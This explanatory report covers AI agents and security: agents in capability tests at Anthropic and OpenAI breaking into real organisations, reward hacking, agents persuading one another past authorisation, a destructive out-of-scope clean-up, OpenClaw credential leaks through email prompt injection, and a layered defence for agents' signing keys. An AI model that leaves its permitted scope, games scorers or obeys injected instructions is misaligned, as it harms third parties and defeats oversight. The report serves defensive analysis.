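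Finding unknown vulnerabilities is perhaps a better example of a new ability, at least for criminals. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time identified an attacker with an exploit that it believes AI helped develop for an unknown flaw. The flaw was in a popular tool for administering computers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but its own errors probably interfered with the plan. Google told the tool's maker, which released a fix.

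Hijacking is the clearest case of something AI made possible, since nobody could hijack an agent before organisations started using them.

Statistics on the speed and number of attacks are weaker evidence. CrowdStrike reports that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% in 2025, but this doesn't show that AI caused the increase, some of which may come from more groups adopting AI. The average time that criminals took to move beyond the first computer they entered fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025, but it had already fallen every year since 2021, when it was 98 minutes. In CrowdStrike's example of a fast intrusion, which doesn't mention AI, a caller persuaded a law firm employee to grant access and tried to copy files out within four minutes.

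### Why developers' reports undercount misuse

A developer can examine requests to its own models, but it usually has no record of what attackers do with other developers' models. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. If an attacker switches to another company's model halfway through a campaign, Anthropic may not see the rest.

Google doesn't believe the attackers behind the exploit it discovered used its own Gemini model, according to a report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Google could study the exploit, but if another model produced it, Google had no log of the requests. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no company has a log to check. CrowdStrike linked two ransomware programs to WormGPT, a model tuned for cybercrime, because both contained encryption flaws specific to that model's templates. If the criminals had corrected the flaws,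 CrowdStrike might never have made the connection.

Developers also miss some misuse of the models they host, especially when attackers use stolen keys. A developer that investigates carefully and publishes the results will therefore seem to have a bigger problem than one that doesn't look. Claude is probably prominent in the documented campaigns in large part because Anthropic publishes so much. In 2025, CrowdStrike monitored online forums used by both criminals and other people, and ChatGPT came up far more often than any other model. CrowdStrike attributes this mainly to ChatGPT's general popularity.

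## What goes wrong when no attacker is involved?

An agent can also break into other people's systems when nobody wants it to. In the most serious known cases of 2026, AI developers told their agents to attack computers as a test of the models' abilities, and the agents attacked real organisations as well as the test targets.

Accidents like these have three main causes, and one accident can involve all of them. One is a mistaken or badly configured boundary. A task's authorised scope is the set of systems and actions that the systems' owner has permitted. People usually describe this scope to the agent in words and enforce it with technical controls, such as a network with no internet connection. If the description is wrong or a control is missing, an agent can attack a stranger's computer while following its instructions.

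The agent's goal may also reward it for going beyond the permitted systems. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high score more likely. An agent may learn to get a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

Finally, a credential may allow more than the task needs. An agent that misjudges its task can then do more damage, because the system that receives its request treats the request as authorized. The extra access doesn't make the misjudgment itself more likely.

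### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that happened when a boundary was missing. In July the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that in six of them Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April.

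All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Irregular supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company noticed. Claude had permission to attack the fictional companies in the exercises but had none from the real organisations, and Anthropic could not have given that permission on their behalf.

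The most serious harm occurred in four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in this exercise shared its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, Claude eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

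In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach a fictional company by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

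In the last incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. When it found that the computer was unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic has since promised to monitor test records continuously and check its contractors' systems more rigorously. It thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly specified which systems were in scope. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training and made organisational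 changes.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. That description fits the research model, which stopped once it had better information, more closely than it fits Opus 4.7, which worked out that its target was real and continued anyway. The research model was the newest of the three, which may suggest that newer models behave better, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents in three different exercises are not a controlled comparison.

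### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Anthropic began its review because of an incident OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which agents got past an existing boundary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw to retrieve a flag. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. To measure the models' full abilities, it had left out many of the safeguards in its public products.

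The agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with agents working on other tasks. They did both, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online. Some agents recognised that finding a credential did not give them its owner's permission to use it. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but added that it served the goal.

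According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Others gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

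Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

#### Why the agents did it

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. The instructions gave agents no good way to report a broken task, and OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

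Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

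OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as a search for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool it. If this is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the incentive to attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

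Earlier training probably contributed. In one training task OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents searched for such shortcuts more often as training went on. It had also trained models to work together using an approved tool, and believes this taught them to look for other ways to cooperate when the tool was missing.

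The agents also influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't permit it. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, which the first agent treated as authorisation. This is close to the confused deputy problem, except that neither agent had the authority to run the code. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

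#### What OpenAI missed and changed

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the ExploitGym runs, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its security tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a sign that developers' safeguards may not be keeping pace with their models.

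After the attack, OpenAI withdrew the research model, isolated its test machines more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now requires a monitoring system to read the reasoning of capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. When the system raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to ask for help or stop when a task seems impossible.

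OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This test favours the monitor, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the same incident. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a series of further incidents followed the early changes, and OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models again in late September. It resumed in October with stronger protections and the models cut off from the internet.

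### Credentials that allow too much

The Hugging Face case also involved an overly broad credential. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential because they needed to download software packages from an internal service. It also let them upload files there, and in May some agents began using these files as messages. At that stage they had not exploited any flaw, because the credential allowed uploads. Sharing the credential also made it harder to confine a problem to one task. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new research tasks in early July.

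Ordinary coding agents can do damage without attacking anything. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a case that the company's own monitoring found. According to NeuralTrust, which sells security products for AI agents, the agent was authorised to delete, but it ran a destructive clean-up on machines the user had not named. The agent evidently had working access to those machines but not the user's approval to touch them.

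A filter that looks for malicious requests would probably not have helped, since deleting old machines is routine work. A credential that covered only the machines the user named would have stopped the agent from deleting any others, whatever it had concluded about them. A backup could limit the harm, but only if the same credential couldn't delete it. A mistaken cryptocurrency transfer has no equivalent of a backup.

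The system card classes such behaviour as severity 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Other examples are switching off monitoring and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5, despite being the better coding agent. NeuralTrust notes that OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

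### How often agents go out of scope

Incidents show what can happen but not how often. AISI and OpenAI have measured this in simulations, with very different results.

AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as pursuing a goal through actions that are out of scope or that the instructions expressly forbid. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

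In a separate test that began on 25 July, AISI asked agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and models from another developer took the rest. Unlike Claude in Anthropic's exercises, these agents had written instructions about which systems were out of scope, so missing instructions are a less likely explanation.

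AISI also tested whether agents would carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or a supplier they rely on. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The test was entirely simulated, and OpenAI's usual filters for dangerous requests were off.

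OpenAI's test, ExploitGym Honeypot, imitates the situation that led to the Hugging Face attack. The honeypot is a decoy service that the agent could exploit but that lies outside its authorised scope. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, GPT-5.6 Cyber left the permitted scope in 5.51% of graded runs, while the newer GPT-6 Cyber did so in only 0.07%. These tests left out the safety instructions that OpenAI gives the model in actual use. Help Net Security reports that with those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope every time.

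| Test | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cheating in cybersecurity tests | An attempt at an out-of-scope or prohibited action | GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.6% of tests |
| AISI, three connected networks | An unsanctioned action | Several models, 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) |
| AISI, simulated supply chain | A completed attack on out-of-scope targets | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% of runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% |
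| OpenAI, ExploitGym Honeypot | Exploiting an out-of-scope service | GPT-6 Cyber, 0.07% of runs; GPT-5.6 Cyber, 5.51% |

The tests in the table count different things, so their results don't show that GPT-6 Cyber is about 400 times safer than GPT-6 Astra. A failed attempt at something prohibited would add to the 12.6%, but not to a count of completed attacks. The opportunities also differ, because one test may offer a tempting shortcut in every run while another offers it rarely. In the test with three networks, several actions could occur in one run, so dividing 19 by 122 would not give the share of runs that went wrong. Calculating a rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from its two actions would require knowing how many of the 122 runs used that model.

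Safeguards also have a large effect. In a test that OpenAI created after the Hugging Face incident, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise the company's infrastructure when it added ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A result from a model without these protections is weak evidence of how often customers would see the same behaviour, but it shows what the protections have to prevent.

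Comparisons within one test are more useful, but they still need careful interpretation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, citing a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI's supply-chain test suggests the opposite. Both results could be right. Astra is better at attacking systems, so it may complete more attacks even if it starts fewer. AISI also tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI's coding tasks may offer few chances to attack anyone.

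#### What 0.07% means in practice

At a rate of 0.07%, GPT-6 Cyber would exploit something out of scope in about 70 of 100,000 runs. Its predecessor, at 5.51%, would do so in about 5,510. The improvement is large, but users of a popular agent could easily start 100,000 runs. Even with 1,000 runs at the lower rate, the chance of at least one violation is about 50%, assuming the runs are independent.

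These numbers are not forecasts, because OpenAI designed the test to provoke violations, and most ordinary work would give the model less reason to leave its scope. The safety instructions should lower the rate further. However, a perfect score doesn't establish a rate of zero. If a model passed 1,000 runs without a violation, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 in every 100,000. The Insider reports that OpenAI also worries that models may recognise a test and behave differently. Outside researchers have so far verified little of what OpenAI has published about GPT-6 Cyber.

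The assumption that violations are independent may also fail. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others, so the violations were clustered. Even a few violations can do harm. The six runs that Anthropic found were about 0.004% of those it reviewed, but they reached three organisations and the 15 computers that ran Claude's package.

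## What are the risks when an agent can use passwords and signing keys?

A password gets a user into one service, while a signing key produces a signature that travels with a file. To sign a software release, a program first computes a hash of the file, a fixed-length number that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. It then uses the hash and the secret signing key to produce the signature. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature against it using the matching public key, which the maintainer publishes.

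A valid signature on a software file proves only that someone signed it with the maintainer's key and that nobody has changed it since. People who install software tend to assume also that the file is safe and that the maintainer meant to sign it, because normally only the maintainer can use the key.

A valid signature on the wrong file does more harm than a visible failure. If the agent that maintains a software library can't get a release signed, the release is late, the maintainer notices, and nobody else is affected. If the agent instead signs a release that contains a stranger's malicious change, nothing seems wrong. Users' computers check the signature, accept it and install the release, often automatically.

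An attacker can exploit an agent's access to a key by stealing the key or by getting the agent to use it. Organisations have much better defences against theft than against misuse.

### Where the secret is kept

Sambrook and Sovio compare three ways of storing a secret in software with their own approach, which uses hardware.

| Storage | How it works | Who can still read the secret |
|---|---|---|
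| Plain file | The secret sits in a settings file or a key file on the agent's computer | Any tool the agent can call, and any malware running under the same account |
| Software vault | A separate service holds the secret and hands it over when a program needs it | Anyone who can copy the memory of the program that received it |
| Injection at run time | An isolated program receives the secret when it runs and never writes it to disk | Anyone with enough rights on the computer to read that program's memory |
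| Hardware keystore | The device creates the key and uses it on request | Nobody, unless they can attack the device itself |

Agents' passwords and keys are most often stored in plain files, which are the least safe option. Sambrook and Sovio cite an earlier experiment in which a simple prompt injection extracted secrets from such files in seconds. Vaults and supplying secrets only at run time are safer, because a thief who copies the disk doesn't get the secrets. But the key still has to be in the computer's memory while a program uses it. A hardware keystore avoids this by doing the signing itself and returning only the signature. The protection is strongest for keys created on the device, because a copy of an imported key may survive elsewhere.

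Passwords are harder to keep from an agent than signing keys, because a device can sign without revealing the key, but a service has to receive a password to check it. The owner can have another program add the password after the request leaves the agent, so that the model never sees it, or can instead give the agent a token that permits only certain actions. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* argues for this kind of delegated access over encrypting the stored secrets. Auth0 has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells software for managing logins, but encrypting a file does achieve little if every tool the agent uses receives the decrypted contents.

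### The OpenClaw leaks

OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It works best when its user lets it manage email and a calendar, run programs, browse the web and send messages (Krebs on Security, 2026), so it needs credentials for many services. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reviewed the code and found that OpenClaw stored access tokens and other credentials in unencrypted files. In early 2026, researchers and criminals found several ways to reach those files.

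The easiest way in was through OpenClaw's control panel, a web page from which the user runs the agent. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that on 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of these panels open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from the agent's settings, and also gained full control of the isolated environment in which the agent ran by typing requests into the chat window. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that OpenClaw did not require a login by default until late January. Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw installation, and the first probes arrived within minutes.

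The number of users at serious risk is hard to estimate, because an installation can be visible online without exposing its secrets. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 installations exposed to the internet between 27 January and 8 February. The security company Modat found 1,487 machines announcing the service but could reach the control panel on only 88 of them. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, as saying that eight of the installations he checked by hand had no authentication. The others had varying levels of protection.

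Malware also took keys from at least one real user. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the cybersecurity company Hudson Rock had found a computer from which malware had copied OpenClaw's files. The files included a token for connecting to the agent and the private key that the user's device used to sign messages and prove its identity. The malware was probably a variant of Vidar, a program that criminals have used since 2018. It searched for types of file and folder that often contain secrets, and had no feature specific to OpenClaw. Hudson Rock says a thief could, for example, use the key to sign messages as the victim's device, but does not report that anyone did.

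A third way was prompt injection. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes a demonstration by Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of Archestra.AI. He sent an email containing hidden instructions to an inbox that OpenClaw could read, then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer. Sambrook and Sovio write that OpenClaw lost private keys to an email injection in under five minutes, and present this as a leak from a system in real use, but the Hacker News article they cite is about the malware infection. The public evidence supports somewhat less than their account suggests, namely a real theft by malware and a successful test by email.

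OpenClaw users can also install add-ons written by strangers. Auth0 reports that researchers found 341 malicious add-ons in the project's public library, and that the number later passed 800, about a fifth of the library. The attackers mainly wanted the credentials in OpenClaw's plaintext files, which every add-on could read.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar weakness in another agent, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw has since been patched.

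Moving secrets to a safer place doesn't necessarily remove old copies. According to OpenClaw's documentation, records of past sessions can contain private messages and tool output, and the agent's working folders can accumulate copies of files it has handled. The developers advise users to assume that anything in OpenClaw's data folder may contain secrets.

If the keys had been in a hardware keystore, the malware and the add-ons would have found no key file to copy, but the person typing into an open chat window could still have asked the agent to sign something.

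### Why hardware does not prevent misuse

A hardware keystore will sign anything that arrives through a valid session, even if a maintenance agent sent it because of a hidden instruction in a bug report. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its authority.

Sambrook and Sovio gave three language models access to a keystore, switched off every other protection, and placed instructions in documents that the models read. In 18 of 108 attempts, the model had the keystore sign a file that the attacker had chosen, even though the key was never exposed.

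Keeping signing keys in hardware is still worthwhile because it makes them harder to steal. An attacker with a stolen key can sign any number of files on their own computer, and the owner has no record of it. If the attacker can only misuse an agent, they have to go through the owner's systems, where the owner can limit the number of signatures, log each one and cut off access. For a widely used library, though, one bad signature may be enough to harm many users.

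### The five layers of checks

Sambrook and Sovio of Huawei published a design in August 2026 that puts four layers of checks in front of the hardware. They assume that the agent cannot be trusted.

1. The owner registers the agent in advance, along with the most it may ever do. An unregistered program cannot open a session with the keystore.
2. Each conversation gets its own short session with a limit on the number of signatures. The software stores the user's request word for word before the agent reads any outside material, and the agent cannot alter it afterwards.
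3. Ordinary software applies fixed rules. It checks that the agent may use the tool, that it has signatures left, and that the file matches the one the owner approved, if there is one. It also marks the session if the agent has fetched material from the internet.
4. A second language model compares the user's original request with what the agent is about to do, and can block it. A person must then approve the request if this model is unsure, if the session carries the mark from the third layer, or if the owner approved no file beforehand.
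5. The hardware keystore signs the file and returns only the signature.

Most of the protection comes from the third layer's comparison of files, which Sambrook and Sovio call a commitment check. Before the agent reads anything, the owner registers a hash of the file they want signed. The hash is a 256-bit number computed from the file with SHA-256, a standard method, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. When the agent later asks for a signature, the software computes the hash of the file the agent submitted. If the two hashes differ, the software refuses the request in less than a millisecond.

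The check doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the injected text was. It works the same way whether the malicious instruction came from a document or a tampered tool description. Sambrook and Sovio think the same principle could apply elsewhere, for example by fixing a payment's amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice.

The check fails if the agent can register a new hash for itself, so this design leaves the tools for registering hashes and approving requests off the agent's list. OpenClaw's history shows why this is necessary. MITRE describes a flaw, disclosed in February, that let an attacker change the agent's settings after its user clicked a malicious link. The attacker could then turn off the requirement for the user to confirm actions. According to a later security notice listed by OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source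 software, OpenClaw's developers now let the agent change only a few of its own settings. The reason given in the notice is the same as Sambrook and Sovio's, that the model is not a trusted party.

### Two requests to the maintenance agent

How much the commitment check can do depends on whether the file exists when the work begins.

In one case, the maintainer of the library reads and approves a patch, registers its hash, and asks the agent to apply the patch and have the change signed. While working, the agent reads a bug report with hidden text telling it to add a line that weakens a security check. If the agent obeys, the altered patch no longer matches the registered hash, and the keystore refuses to sign it. If the agent ignores the text, the hashes match, and the keystore can sign without interrupting the maintainer again, provided no outside material is marked in the session.

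The hash can cover only what the maintainer knows in advance. A normal entry in a project's history includes the time of the change, which doesn't exist yet. The prototype leaves such details out and signs only the content and the entry's message, so standard tools can't yet verify its signatures. Sambrook and Sovio leave that problem for later work. Signing a finished release would raise a similar problem, because the maintainer would need to know that building the approved code always produces exactly the same file.

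In the other case, the maintainer asks the agent to find and fix the bug. No patch exists yet, so there is no hash to register. The agent reads the report and the code, writes a patch and requests a signature. Fixed rules can still confirm that the agent may sign and hasn't used up its allowance, but they can't determine whether this is the right patch. The intent check in the fourth layer can't guarantee that either, because it relies on a model that attackers can mislead. Without a hash, the guarantee depends on the maintainer, who has to read the patch and approve it. If nobody answers in time, the software refuses the request.

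A project could turn the second case into the first by splitting the job. The agent would write the patch in a session with no access to the keystore. The maintainer would then review the patch and register its hash, and a new session would sign it. This doesn't reduce the reviewing, but the maintainer can approve a fixed file when they choose instead of answering a request while the agent waits.

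Neither route protects against a bad approval. If the maintainer misses a flaw in the patch and approves it, the hash still matches and the keystore signs the flawed code.

### What the test found

Sambrook and Sovio tested the design with three user tasks and four attacks. Three of the attacks injected an instruction to sign a different file, in one case before starting the main task. The fourth injected an instruction to read out a private key. They ran each of the 12 combinations four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for a total of 144 attempts. In the protected runs, the owner had registered the correct file's hash beforehand.

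| Attack | Attempts | Successes without the design | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different file | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 |
| Sign a different file before the main task | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 |
| Reveal the private key | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 |
| All attacks | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 |

The 18.1% combines two comparisons. For the signing attacks, the unprotected agent used a keystore with the other checks switched off, while for the attacks on the key, it had access to a folder with the key in a plain file. The figure also doesn't estimate how often ordinary agents would fall for an attack, because the models had been told to follow every instruction they met. Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which resisted 47 of 48 attacks by itself. Including it would lower the unprotected rate to about 14%.

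Zero successes in 144 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval given by Sambrook and Sovio. Even that limit is somewhat too low, because many of the attempts repeated the same scenario.

In another way, the 2.6% figure understates the protection the design offers. If the software works correctly, it will always refuse a file with the wrong hash, whichever model the agent uses. The test didn't cover the more realistic dangers, such as a programming error in the checks or an attacker who controls the computer's operating system. Sambrook and Sovio exclude attackers with that control, as well as physical attacks on the device. They ran the test attacks on a software imitation of a keystore and separately confirmed that the design works with a physical security chip. Using an imitation shouldn't affect the result for the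 signing attacks, since the hash comparison happens before a request reaches the device.

The evidence is weaker for work that nobody can approve beforehand. In one test, a malicious server gave two models misleading descriptions of their tools, and the models had to decide for themselves what to sign. Without protection, 56 of 60 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded under a rule requiring a person's approval. But no person took part in the test. The requests timed out, and the software treated this as a refusal. When Sambrook and Sovio tested legitimate work of this kind, their software approved the requests automatically. The test shows that doubtful requests reach the approval step, but it does not show whether a busy maintainer would reject the bad ones.

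### The cost in delay and attention

The computing time is small for a project that signs a few releases a week. A signature takes about 0.35 seconds on the physical chip when the owner has registered a hash, and about a second more if the intent check also runs. When 20 agents shared one chip, the average wait rose to 31 seconds, and 67 of 100 requests failed because sessions expired before the slow chip could finish. Sambrook and Sovio intend the design for occasional, valuable signatures, not for services that sign every request.

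Someone who receives many approval requests may start to accept them without reading them, and an attacker can exploit this by causing a flood of requests. The intent check reduces the number by blocking crude attacks before they reach a person, but the prototype doesn't limit how many requests it can send to the owner. Approving every signature by hand would be simpler than using five layers and about as safe, if the person reads each request carefully. The layers therefore save the most effort when the owner can register a hash beforehand. They help much less when an agent works alone overnight, because its requests will either wait for someone or expire.

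### Expiry and revocation

Owners can also limit the damage from a stolen credential by making it expire quickly. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, a session lasted 300 seconds and allowed 15 signatures, so a stolen session would soon be useless. A five-minute limit would have made it harder for the attackers who took about three hours to turn one stolen credential into control of a company's cloud systems, unless they could keep obtaining new credentials.

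Expiry does much less against misuse, because an agent can read a malicious instruction and request a signature within seconds, while its session is still valid. The system that issues short-lived credentials also has to recognise the agent. If it does so with a permanent key stored in a plain file, a thief can steal that key instead. The Cloud Security Alliance found that OpenClaw's pairing codes expired after an hour, but OpenClaw kept other credentials unencrypted too, and a thief could use those for as long as they remained valid.

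Revoking a credential means withdrawing it before it expires. This can be quick for a password or token, because the service that checks it can start refusing it. But the owner still has to discover the theft and identify everything the thief took. The victim of the OpenClaw malware would have needed to replace the token, the device's key and any other credential in the copied files.

Revoking a signing key is slower, because other people's computers check the signatures. Each computer has to receive notice of the revocation, and some may never check for it. Revocation also casts doubt on the legitimate releases that the owner signed with the same key. Unless a reliable record shows when each signature was made, users can't easily tell those releases from the thief's, and the owner may have to sign everything again with a new key.

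If an attacker misused the agent but never obtained the key, the owner may be able to keep the key and withdraw only the bad releases. To do this, the owner needs a complete log of what the keystore signed. The prototype keeps an ordinary log that an intruder could edit, and Sambrook and Sovio recommend that real deployments use a log that reveals tampering.

They also warn against letting the agent and the maintainer share a key. If the agent can run commands on a computer where the maintainer's usual tools have access to that key, it can get signatures through those tools and bypass the checks. Giving the agent its own key, and keeping the maintainer's key off any machine the agent can use, prevents this. The maintainer can then revoke the agent's key after an incident and keep signing with their own.

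## What changes when an agent encrypts, decrypts or writes cryptographic code?

An agent may encrypt data with a tool or write a program that does so, and the main danger in both cases is a mistake that nobody notices. An agent may also read messages after someone's device has decrypted them, and those messages can leak even if the encryption works perfectly.

### How encryption can look right and be unsafe

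Encryption combines a message with a secret key to produce ciphertext, which should look like random data. Many modern methods also need a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. The nonce isn't secret, and the sender usually transmits it with the ciphertext.

A common design uses the key and nonce to generate a keystream, a string of random-looking bits as long as the message. It then XORs each bit of the message with the corresponding bit of the keystream, which gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The recipient has the same key and nonce, so they can generate the same keystream and apply XOR again to recover the message.

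Suppose an agent sends two one-letter answers, Y and N, which computers usually store as 01011001 and 01001110. By mistake, it encrypts both with the same key and nonce.

| | First answer | Second answer | XOR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 01011001 (Y) | 01001110 (N) | 00010111 |
| Keystream | 10110100 | 10110100 | 00000000 |
| Ciphertext | 11101101 | 11111010 | 00010111 |

An eavesdropper who sees only the two ciphertexts can XOR them. The identical keystreams cancel out, leaving the XOR of the two messages, 00010111. Because this isn't all zeros, the eavesdropper can tell that the answers differ. If they learn that the first answer was Y, they can XOR it with 00010111 to get N, without the key. With longer messages, they can guess a common word in one and check whether it turns the same part of the other into readable text. If the agent had used a fresh nonce for the second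 answer, the keystreams would have differed and the XOR of the ciphertexts would have looked random.

Each ciphertext looks normal by itself and decrypts correctly, so a programmer who tests the code by encrypting a message, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original would find no problem.

Authenticated encryption adds a tag that lets the recipient detect changes to the ciphertext. Without it, with some ciphers, an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. Authenticated encryption still needs a new nonce for each message. In AES-GCM, one of the most common methods, a repeated nonce can let an attacker work out the key that protects the tags and then forge messages (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026, *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*).

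Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a Rust program that generated a random nonce correctly but then used it twice. It compiled without errors because Rust can check a nonce's length but not whether the program has used it before. The program seems to have encrypted the same text both times, so little would have leaked, but a developer who copied the pattern for different messages would expose them.

Running several copies of an agent can also cause nonce reuse. If the copies share a key and each numbers its messages from one, using those numbers as nonces, they will repeat each other's nonces even though no copy repeats its own.

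### A free choice of algorithm or one safe operation

If an owner gives an agent a general cryptographic library, the agent must choose the algorithm, key length and nonce, and it can get any of them wrong. The owner can instead provide a narrow tool that accepts only a message and the name of a key. The tool always uses the same authenticated encryption method and creates a fresh nonce itself, so the agent can't repeat one. As with signing, the agent doesn't need to see the key.

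Some indirect evidence suggests that leaving the details to the model is risky. Elsayed and colleagues asked models to explain how to generate nonces securely before writing any code. The models could explain this correctly, but only 6.7% of the programs they then wrote compiled, compared with 35% after a plain request. Most of the failed programs called functions that don't exist. When the instructions named the exact functions to use, all ten of GPT-4o's AES-GCM programs compiled, but such instructions worked much less well for other models and algorithms. A narrow tool would avoid the problem because the agent would not have to remember the functions, though Elsayed and colleagues didn't test one.

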